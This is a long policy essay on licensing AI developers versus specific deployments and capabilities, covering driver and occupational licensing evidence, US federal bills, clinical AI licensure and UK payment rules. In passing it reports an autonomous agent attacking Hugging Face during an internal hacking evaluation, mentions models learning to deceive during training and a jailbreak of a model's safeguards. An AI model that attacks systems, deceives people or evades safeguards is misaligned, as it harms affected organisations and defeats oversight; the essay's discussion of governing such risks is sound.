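# Licensing AI Capabilities and Deployments Instead of Developers, and What the Evidence on Licensing Predicts

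## What a license is and what can be licensed in AI

A license is an authority's permission to do something that is illegal without it. The authority can attach conditions to the license, narrow it, suspend it or revoke it. Governments license physicians, drivers and banks, and some researchers and lawmakers want them to license artificial intelligence too. Some proposals would license the company that builds a powerful AI model, while others would license the particular job that a deployed AI system does. Most of the evidence on how licensing works comes from older licenses, especially those for new drivers and for occupations.

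The American *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, defines "license" more broadly to include certificates, approvals and registrations. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing policies because the alternatives to licensing differ considerably in what they forbid.

### Licenses and their alternatives

The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) sorts the rules on occupations by what they protect. A license protects both a title and the work. A person who practices medicine without one breaks the law, and a state board holds license holders to its standards. Certification protects only the title. A medical assistant can work without certification from a professional body, but only those who have earned it may use the title "Certified Medical Assistant". Registration requires being on a list, with no test of quality. A building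 contractor typically gives the state a name, an address and a description of services, and shows no proof of training.

Product approval applies to a thing instead of a person. A drug maker must get a regulator's approval to sell a medicine for a stated use, and the pharmacist who dispenses it needs a separate license. Under liability, anyone may act without prior permission, but whoever causes harm must pay for it, such as a plumber who floods a kitchen.

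Names are a poor guide to which of these applies. The National Governors Association points out that a "certified nurse aide" in a US nursing home effectively holds a license, since nobody may do that work there without the certificate. Governments also combine the instruments. In the UK, *PART 2 Registration* (2024) of the payment rules requires a firm that wants permission to start payments for customers to also carry insurance, or a comparable guarantee, against its liability for unauthorized or faulty payments.

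Every license has a scope, meaning the tasks, users, settings and (for a machine) degree of autonomy that it covers. Scope also affects whether an activity suits licensing. Nebraska's guidance, which the National Governors Association quotes, favors a license when the potential harm is serious enough, practitioners work independently and nobody can supervise them closely, the scope is clear enough to tell apart from other work, and the acts are not mostly things anyone may do. AI agents often meet the supervision condition, but they fit the last two poorly because one general-purpose system can do a wide range of jobs, and many of them, such as answering email or paying a bill, are things people do for themselves without needing permission.

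### Models, products and deployments

An AI model is trained software, a very large set of numbers that turns an input such as text into an output. A company makes a product by adding instructions, tools and an interface to a model. A deployment is that product in use in a particular setting, for particular users. The European Union's AI Act assigns duties along similar lines. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Act's three roles: the model provider, the system provider who builds an application, and the deployer who uses it under its own authority.

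An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions with tools, not only by producing text. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a small office shop that the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run. The agent chose stock, set prices and managed inventory. It lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Months later, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", it did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At *The Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system then lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. An inspector who had tested only the model, or only the shop in Anthropic's offices, would have had little warning of what happened at the *Journal*.

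Agents also vary in how much they do alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent can ask before every step, while one that can only call a calculator may run all day unattended. Its five levels run from a user who directs the work to one who can only watch and press an emergency off-switch. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses the same five role names for consumer finance, but in the middle role the consultant is the AI, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is the human. A license that granted "consultant-level autonomy" would therefore need to specify which scale applies.

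### Six things a government could license

Suppose a household wants an agent to pay its bills. The agent reads the electricity, phone and rent bills that arrive by email, compares each with earlier ones, checks the bank balance and sends the money. A laboratory trained the underlying model, a startup built the agent on it, and a budgeting service runs the agent for its subscribers. A government could intervene at six points.

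| What the license attaches to | Who applies | What the authority tests | What it could revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The laboratory | Security, testing and safety practices across the company | The right to train or release powerful models |
| Model | The laboratory, once per model | The model's abilities and dangerous behavior before release | That model's release, and with it every product that depends on it |
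| Capability | Anyone who offers or uses automated payment | Safeguards against payments the account holder never approved | The power to move money, while the agent goes on reading bills |
| Deployment | The startup, for this agent and this task | Errors on real bills, resistance to fake invoices, quality of the logs | Unsupervised payment, or payment above a set sum |
| Operator | The budgeting service | Capital, insurance, staff and complaint handling | The service's right to run any such agent |
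| User | The household | Identity, and a grasp of what it is handing over | The household's right to delegate payments |

A developer license or a model license, in the upper rows, could stop a laboratory from releasing something dangerous to everyone, but its tests would show little about whether this bill-paying agent pays the right landlord. Existing rules on developers mostly stop short of licensing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists two that use computing power as a proxy for ability: the EU presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set reporting thresholds at 10<sup>26</sup>. The paper criticizes such rules for dictating what developers must do as models grow stronger while leaving mostly open who may then obtain the ability. Capability licenses and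 user licenses address that gap. A user license looks excessive for household bills, but less so for an agent that finds security holes in other people's software.

A deployment license addresses a narrower question, which *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) phrases as "is this AI allowed to operate here, for this purpose, under these conditions?" The answer must be specific to be useful. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that permission to compare products should not include permission to pay for them, and that a reviewer should check whether an agent finishes the task, stays within its authorized limits and leaves a usable record. Feng and colleagues propose a similar "autonomy certificate" that caps how independently one agent may act. It holds only for a given model, set of tools and setting, and lapses if any of them changes. Under that rule, the startup would have to return to the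 certifier after switching to a newer model, or after letting the agent open a credit line when the balance ran low. Such a certificate would be a license only if the law forbade running the agent without one.

A deployment license can also be graduated, starting with narrow, supervised permission and widening after set conditions are met. The household might approve every payment for the first few months, then let the agent pay familiar bills of the usual size, and only later let it deal with new payees.

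Some of the technical components for limits like these already exist. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes AP2, a new system for payments by agents that uses a signed mandate to record the authority a user has delegated. The paper also found that individually valid steps can together produce an inconsistent result in authorization, payment or service. A regulator who tested the steps one at a time could miss this inconsistency.

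The operator row has the most existing law. According to the FCA's *Account information services (AIS) and payment initiation services (PIS)*, a UK business that only gathers a customer's account information can register, with no capital requirement and fewer conditions. A business that starts payments from accounts held elsewhere must get authorization and have at least €50,000 in initial capital. Both must hold professional indemnity insurance. Under this kind of activity-based licensing, whoever carries on a listed activity needs permission, whether a person or software does the work. The budgeting service would seem to need authorization once its agent began paying bills instead of only reading them.

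It is less clear how well the UK rules fit agents. Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that the FCA would consider whether agent payments need new regulation, and that consent and liability were still unresolved when an agent starts a transaction. Mills sees another difficulty with general-purpose chatbots, which may influence financial decisions without carrying on any listed activity. About 26% of UK adults in the review's research trust such tools for financial advice, and few realize that the formal routes to redress will not apply.

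Large American financial firms have drawn a similar line on their own between reading account data and making payments. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said in October 2026 that outside AI agents may not move customers' money, though authorized connections may still read balances. Schwab was blocking Meta's agent, Muse, dozens of times a week. A bank's refusal has much the same effect on the customer as a denied license, but it doesn't come from a public authority, and the customer has no regulator to appeal to.

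Registration would be a lighter option. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarizes a tiered scheme proposed by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. The basic tier would give each agent a unique identifier. The next tier would record the agent's function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy, and the top tier would add a bond. At the basic tier, the authorities would know that the bill-paying agent existed but not whether it paid bills well.

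### Two older licensing systems

Graduated driver licensing (GDL) lets new drivers gain experience in stages. A learner first drives under supervision. After passing a road test, the learner gets an intermediate license, which limits risky driving such as trips at night or with teenage passengers, and later a full license. *Teenagers*, an overview by Weast from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, traces the system to New Zealand in 1987 and the first American version to Florida in 1996. Every US state now has some form of GDL, though most apply it only to applicants under 18, and all allow exceptions for certain trips. The CDC's *Graduated Driver Licensing* lists seven usual components, including minimum ages for the first two stages, a minimum number of supervised hours and a mandatory holding period for the learner's permit. Their strength varies widely. Weast describes current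 best practice as at least 70 supervised hours, followed by an intermediate stage with a night restriction starting at 8 p.m. and a ban on all teenage passengers.

Kleiner's *Regulating Occupations* describes occupational licensing as a process in which a government restricts entry and practice to people who have its permission and can show some minimum competence. In 1889, the US Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's power to require physicians to hold a license. In 2025, 21.6% of employed Americans held a license, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The share was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technicians and 59.8% in legal occupations. It was 6.4% in computer and mathematical occupations, which include software developers, and this was the only group in which more people held a certification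 alone than held a license.

### How researchers estimate what a law does

The simplest way to estimate a law's effect is to compare the years before it with the years after, but this can be badly misleading. By Weast's figures, teenage crash deaths in the US fell by half between 1996 and 2024, while graduated driver licensing (GDL) spread. Over the same period, electronic stability control became standard in new cars and teenagers drank less, so the total decline doesn't show how much each change contributed.

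Difference-in-differences is the usual remedy. It compares the change in places that adopted a rule with the change in places that did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crashes per 10,000 teenagers fall from 100 to 70 in a state that passes a law, and from 90 to 80 in a neighboring state that does not. The estimated effect is

(70 − 100) − (80 − 90) = −20,

so the law gets credit for 20 fewer crashes and not for all 30. The two states need not start at the same level. They do need to have been heading the same way, so that without the law the first state would also have seen a fall of about 10. Nobody can observe that directly. Researchers look at whether the two moved together in earlier years, which helps but settles nothing about what came later.

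Selection is the main threat to such comparisons, because states do not adopt laws at random. A legislature may act after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Selection can also bias comparisons between states at a single moment, since New Jersey, the only US state that licenses nobody under 17, may differ from its neighbors in roads and traffic as well as in law. With AI, the applicants might select themselves. If the most careful startups applied first for a deployment license, licensed bill-paying agents would make fewer errors than unlicensed ones even if the license did nothing.

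A law can also reduce harm by reducing exposure, the amount of risky activity, without making the activity itself safer. If teenagers stay home at night, crashes per teenager fall but crashes per mile may not, so a study that reports only one of these rates can mislead readers about how the law works. The harm may also move somewhere else, which researchers call displacement. Crashes that a law prevents at 16 could happen at 18 instead, among drivers who got less practice, though studies of graduated driver licensing (GDL) have disagreed about whether this happens. A household that cannot get a licensed agent might miss its due dates or give its bank password to an unlicensed one, and a count of errors by licensed agents would include neither outcome.

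Anyone who proposes to license AI at any of the six points therefore needs evidence to answer four questions. Does staged permission reduce harm, after accounting for lower exposure and displacement? Does licensing raise the quality of the work, or mainly keep competitors out? Can an authority find violations when the company that runs the bill-paying agent also keeps the agent's logs? And who ends up controlling licensing, the public regulator or the firms that already hold licenses?

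## The case for licensing developers

Supporters of developer licenses argue that some of the worst harms from AI could happen before there is a deployment to license. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The agent turned out to combine OpenAI's GPT with a model that OpenAI had not yet released. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI said the incident happened during an internal evaluation that measured models' hacking ability by prompting them to attempt complex attacks. A rule that applied only to products in use would not have covered the unreleased model.

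### Why supporters start with the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists other failures that inspecting a finished product would miss. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds strong models of its own. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to catch such people. It might use a model in-house to trade on the financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the company's other systems and staff. It might also own a highly capable agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that does. Each might pass a test alone even though the two together pose a serious risk.

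Some dangers would also be hard for a customer to find. If a model learns to deceive people, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that to happen mostly during training. A business that later builds on the model will have little ability to detect the deception, and may itself be deceived.

A single model can also underlie many products. The bill-paying agent from the previous section might share its model with thousands of other services, so an attacker who learned to get around the model's safeguards could use the same method against many of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a widely used AI system to a large bank, whose failures spread to everyone who depends on it. Only the developer can retrain the model, which is a good reason to place at least some of the duties on developers.

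Regulators would also have few companies to watch. A state medical board oversees thousands of physicians, but Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US firms at the frontier, meaning firms that spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars building the most capable systems. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that such firms were easy to follow for several years because they improved their models mainly by training them with more computing power. Regulators could therefore track the chips and energy involved and roughly predict how capable the next model would be. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, adds that a rule aimed at the most expensive training runs automatically exempts smaller developers.

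Supporters also doubt that companies will keep to voluntary limits. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concludes that within two years all three leading developers had weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises. No outside standard prevented this. A license would set one, and the authority could revoke the license, a penalty that would matter even to a very rich company.

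### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the idea of licensing AI developers famous in May 2023. He asked the US Senate to set up an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the license of any company that broke the agency's safety standards. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon expressed a similar view. Microsoft's policy blueprint, also published in May 2023, proposed licenses for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them.

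In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and many co-authors developed the idea in more detail in an academic paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*. They called for safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were building, and some means of enforcement. Licensing was one option for enforcement. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would have licensed companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. The framework also covered models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, so it combined a developer license with something closer to a license for uses.

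Two years later, the same two senators introduced a bill that asked for less. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting the bill's duties to that program, which include handing over details of the model's training and design. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The ban on deployment depends on whether the developer cooperates, so a cooperative developer would not break the law by releasing a model that did badly on the tests.

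OpenAI's emphasis also seems to have shifted. In June 2026, the company published a blueprint for federal law whose first element would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

Writing for Brookings, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission accepted the agency and the standards in Altman's plan but rejected the license, expecting it to enrich incumbents and fail to cover models that anyone can download.

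### Regulating the company instead of the model

Any rule for frontier developers needs a test of who has to comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the usual test, the computing power used to train a model, is a poor one. Their main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which got much better results in mathematics and coding by using more computing power when it answered a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

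Counting the operations is also hard. If a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, a regulator would have to decide whether the first model's work counts. Similar questions arise when a training run fails and restarts, or when a large model covered by the law designs a better architecture for a small model that isn't covered. Every unclear case gives companies a chance to stay just under the threshold and regulators a reason to audit them more closely. Naming dangerous abilities in the law instead might be worse, because if discovering a dangerous ability brought a developer under regulation, the developer would have a motive not to look for one.

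They also oppose basing regulation on uses. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected access to things like jobs, loans or health care. It defined a decision so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to prepare these documents, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. This criticism of the bill is fair, but it is weaker against a narrow deployment license, such as permission for one agent to pay household bills, which would not cover the job advertisement.

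Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company as a whole. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They use spending because it changes more slowly than technology and generalist officials can follow it, and a high threshold spares startups. They borrow the approach from finance, where regulators supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. Drug regulators can instead approve individual products, since a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

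A company-based rule would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and add tools to them, so these arguments matter a great deal if each new model triggers new duties. Under a company-based rule, a developer could report regularly on any major new abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or running, and report separately before a decision likely to raise the risk sharply.

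A company might try to evade the rule by splitting its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that US courts and regulators already know how to see through such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and labor law, and that with so few firms at the frontier, an attempt would be obvious. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models from small developers, Ball and Ramakrishnan think special rules for the largest firms would still be necessary, but they admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else.

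Their argument only partly supports licensing developers, because it is about whom the law should cover, and they deliberately leave open what the law should require. The requirements could be as light as publishing test results or as heavy as those for nuclear power plants, which need an operating license for each site and are inspected continuously. Someone could accept everything they write about spending thresholds and still prefer a duty to disclose over a license.

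### What Congress is considering

By December 2026 several federal proposals aimed at the largest developers were in circulation. Most of them would not create a developer license.

| Proposal | Main effect on developers | What kind of rule it is |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence and requires approval before other advanced systems go public | A ban, plus a license for each model |
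| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bars deployment by developers that do not cooperate with federal testing | A duty to cooperate |
| FRONTIER Act | Requires registration, reports and outside review, and allows temporary emergency orders | Registration, a duty to report and a power to block |
| Senate negotiators' plan | Requires care against catastrophic risks and lets the government stop a release | A duty of care and a power to block |
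| "Kill switch" bill | Requires a means of shutdown and lets the government order its use | A design rule and a power to shut down |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Lets the government block a model if it convinces a court | A power to block, through a court |

A license and a power to block differ mainly in what happens when the authority does nothing. Under a license, the model stays unreleased until the authority approves it, while under a power to block, the developer can release it unless officials learn of a danger in time and can prove enough to stop it.

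The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the closest proposal to Altman's original idea but goes much further. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported in September that developers would have to file plans with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work, and get its final approval before public deployment. The most advanced development would stop until the department had written its rules. In Section 1's terms, the approval is a model license because a developer would need it for each system. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill includes penalties of up to 20 years in prison and is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

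The ban could cover more systems than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Roll Call, the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans. A model that can write a convincing lie would seem to qualify, so the department might have little left to license until it had interpreted these terms.

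The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the most detailed of the proposals. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on July 23. The bill covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its duties increase with the size of the company, measured over the previous three years.

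- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model no later than its release. It must also report a critical safety incident, such as stolen model weights (the numbers that make up the model) or a loss of control, within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, hire an independent auditor every year and normally send the government a quarterly summary of the risks from its internal use of models.
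- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also let a government-licensed reviewer judge whether its precautions are adequate, at least every six months.

One clause of the bill resembles a developer license but is registration in the sense used here. Under it, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement only has to give the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the clause sets no test of safety or competence. The *Administrative Procedure Act*'s broader definition of a license might well cover this requirement, however.

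The bill creates a license for reviewers rather than developers. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are good enough, and it can lose the license if developers it has approved turn out to have inadequate precautions. A reviewer cannot forbid a release. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

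The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal requires a fresh finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million a day. Because these orders cover internal use, the Secretary could in principle have stopped an evaluation like the one that ended at Hugging Face, if someone had recognized the danger beforehand.

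Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of triggers applies to part of this design. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which settles one of their counting problems, but it leaves out computing power used while a model answers. A company that spent $10 billion on many smaller models without crossing the threshold would have no obligations under the bill. The official in charge can raise the thresholds but cannot lower them, so the bill could not easily adapt if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

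Less is public about the plan negotiated by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized it in September, before any text was public, from Reuters reporting based on aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have.

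Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require outside evaluators to have a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage on overriding state laws.

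The "kill switch" bill, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that ignored such an order could owe up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call. The executive branch has been considering another approach, a self-regulatory organization whose rules, according to Lawfare, would legally bind all frontier developers. Whether this would amount to licensing depends on whether an expelled company could keep building models.

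The US government already stops some AI releases without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models after a report that researchers had found a way around the safeguards of one of them. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. If that is right, a statutory license might protect developers more than the current system does, because the licensing authority would have to publish its criteria and justify a refusal.

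### What permission to build cannot test

The biggest weakness of a developer license is that permission to build a model is little evidence that a particular use of it is safe. The shop agent in Section 1 did well in Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at *The Wall Street Journal*. Even an excellent review of Anthropic's security and testing would have produced the same result for both deployments.

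The federal proposals are mostly not designed to cover this kind of failure. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If bill-paying agents made wrong payments that cost each of a million households $100 a year, the total would be $100 million, spread over a million separate mistakes, and none of the Act's duties that depend on catastrophic risk would apply. The Act would override state laws on frontier safety but preserve state rules on how businesses and users deploy AI, so states could still act.

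Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". Safety depends on the systems and processes around a model, and they expect the frontier companies to control most of the widely used ones. That is a good reason to look beyond the model, but a less convincing one to look mainly at the developer. In the household example, a startup built the agent and a budgeting service ran it, and both would be far below a $1 billion threshold.

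A supporter can reply that governments need a developer license to address theft, sabotage and dangerous internal use, and can add deployment licenses for other harms. On this view, a developer license was never meant to establish whether each use is safe. Medicine similarly separates the approval of a drug from the assessment of a pharmacist's competence. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that some rules on particular uses may be justified.

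I think this reply shows that rules for deployments alone would leave a gap, though it doesn't show that a license is the best way to fill it. The Hugging Face attack came out of a test of dangerous abilities, and a licensing authority would probably demand more such tests. It would also have to set conditions for containing them and inspect the work in progress. A duty to report, combined with emergency orders, might achieve much of this with less delay to harmless models, but only if developers noticed problems and reported them honestly.

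Evidence is unlikely to settle the choice soon. Difference-in-differences compares places with and without a rule, and a federal license would cover all five to ten firms at once. The harms the license is meant to prevent are also rare, so if an authority refused a model and no disaster followed, nobody could tell whether the refusal had prevented one.

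## The case for licensing deployments and capabilities

Supporters of deployment licenses would license the job an AI system does instead of the company that develops it, because a regulator can test how well a system does a job but has no similar test for whether a laboratory will cause a catastrophe. To test an agent that pays bills, for example, a regulator could give it a few thousand old bills, add some fakes and count the mistakes. Supporters argue that the harm from most AI systems depends on what the system does, where, and how much it does on its own, and that a regulator can examine all of this before people rely on the system.

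### Risk in use

This argument is most developed in medicine. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the researcher Alon Bergman criticized a 2026 executive order that favors voluntary federal review of some of the most powerful models before release. Bergman said the review covers the model, but "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". Bergman's example is the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Bergman thinks it shows that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results on a hospital's own patients.

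Autonomy changes the risk even when the model, the task and the setting stay the same. If the bill-paying agent drafts each payment for the household to approve, someone may notice that the landlord's account number looks wrong. If it pays without approval, the household may not learn of the mistake until a letter arrives about unpaid rent. A deployment license could allow the agent to draft payments but not to send them without approval.

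A defined task also lets the regulator measure how often an agent makes mistakes. Suppose an agent handles *n* bills without a mistake, and the bills are typical of those it will handle later. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of making no mistakes would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. After 3,000 bills without a mistake, a regulator could be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than one bill in a thousand wrong, and a small startup could afford that test. Ruling out a mistake that happens once in a million bills would take about three million test bills. The method therefore suits common, moderate harms much better than the rare disasters that worry supporters of developer licenses.

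Licensing the job would also cover small companies that the federal proposals leave out, such as the startup and the budgeting service. These companies decide which payments go out unchecked, and a rule about automated payments would apply to them regardless of their size.

Most uses could stay exempt from licensing. Nobody would need permission to use a model to plan a vacation, correct an essay or compare phone contracts unless a legislature had listed that use. A list does leave gaps, because the authority cannot regulate a harm that the legislature failed to foresee.

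A deployment license can make more uses of AI legal. US states already forbid people to practice medicine without a license, so an agent that treats patients alone is close to banned by default. Bergman argues that AI tools for existing clinicians can add only limited capacity, and may worsen burnout by increasing the number of patients each clinician sees. On this view, the only way to make up a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians is to let agents handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision, and a license is how to allow that safely. By contrast, people can already delegate their household bills to whomever they like, so requiring a license for agents that pay them would take away a freedom and need a stronger justification.

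### Examining a machine like a physician

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats medical AI as a medical device. This works best when one manufacturer sells a tool for one narrow job, such as classifying high-risk lung lesions. Newer products do many jobs, and one may combine a model from one company, further training by a second and plug-ins from a third, with nobody clearly accountable to the regulator. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, JAMA Internal Medicine, 2025) proposes licensing such systems much as states license clinicians. The plan, as Penn LDI describes it, has roughly six steps.

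1. The system passes technical tests for each ability it will use, as a medical student passes national board examinations.
2. It works under supervision in nationally accredited "implementation centers", the equivalent of a residency.
3. It receives a license that lists its functions (reading images, for example), the patients it may serve and its degree of autonomy. The license comes with guidance on how a clinician should supervise each function.
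4. Each health system's AI committee decides which of the licensed functions to allow locally. The committee monitors the results and can switch the system off.
5. The system takes updated tests every year, and a board reviews its clinical results.
6. The board hears complaints. It can put the system on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke the license, and it publishes a database of the models it has disciplined.

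Bressman and colleagues would ideally give this work to a new federal board. Existing bodies could also share it, with the FDA assessing systems before they reach the market and state medical boards handling discipline. A developer would then not have to apply to 50 states separately.

The fourth step matters most for the problem raised at the end of the previous section, that we can infer little about a particular use from permission to build a model. A national license would have a milder form of the same weakness, because a system that did well in an implementation center might do badly with another hospital's patients, equipment and habits. A local committee could catch this, at least in a hospital with the staff to run one.

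*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) proposes specific requirements for a license. Bergman told Penn LDI that a system would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and pass any relevant specialty exams to the same standard. It would then treat a set number of patients in the clinic where it would work, while human clinicians reviewed the cases. The license would cover a defined scope in that setting. For instance, the system might be allowed to take medical histories and recommend next steps, but need a clinician to prescribe. The license would expire after one or two years. A new office in the federal health department, funded by developer fees, would run the scheme, and its certification would bind the states.

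The exam is probably the weakest part of both plans. A written test is useful for people because a person who can answer the questions usually has many ordinary abilities that the test leaves out, such as noticing that a patient has misunderstood. Software that passes may lack those abilities, so most of the useful evidence would have to come from the supervised period. But Bergman's own example is a rural health center that has lost most or all of its physicians, so the clinic that most needs the agent would have hardly anyone to supervise it. Remote reviewers could help, though they would see a record of the visit and not the patient.

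The two plans also have to settle who is liable when the system harms someone. Bressman and colleagues tie liability to autonomy. The supervising clinician and the institution could be liable under a restricted license or for riskier functions, and the developer becomes liable as the system gains autonomy. This gives developers good reason not to ask for autonomy too early. It might also tempt them never to ask, and to leave busy clinicians nominally in charge of systems they hardly have time to check.

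### A license for a function

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional association of US physicians, accepts part of this approach but rejects the comparison with a doctor. The AMA's page *Who can be licensed as a physician?* states that AI cannot be. In October 2026 the association published a framework for AI agents that take on clinical work. Its central principle, according to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026), is that an agent needs supporting evidence before it performs a clinical function and must keep performing well afterward. Four questions then guide the decision, covering which tasks the agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for it.

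Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) quotes the framework's footnote defining "licensure" as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity", as distinct from a license to practice medicine. A physician's license is very broad, and the law lets physicians and hospitals decide much of what a physician will attempt. An agent with permission to interpret one kind of scan would have no such discretion. A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would instead license the company behind the AI as a health care provider.

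The AMA followed the framework with a brief on liability. As Nonalgorithmic summarizes it, developers are responsible for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. The brief divides responsibility by control, whereas Bressman and colleagues divide it mainly by autonomy. The AMA's rule seems fairer to busy clinicians, who would not automatically be responsible for mistakes that nobody in their position could have caught. But it could be slower to apply, since a court would have to establish who could have prevented each error. Neither document is law, so a hospital could ignore the AMA's framework without breaking any rule.

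### Old licenses and new agents

Financial regulators have not needed a new license to regulate AI agents. On November 24, 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published its expectations for banks, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that the boundary lies between informing and acting. Once an agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, the firm behind it must work out which of those activities need authorization. Parliament sets the boundary, so a business cannot avoid it by calling itself a technology provider.

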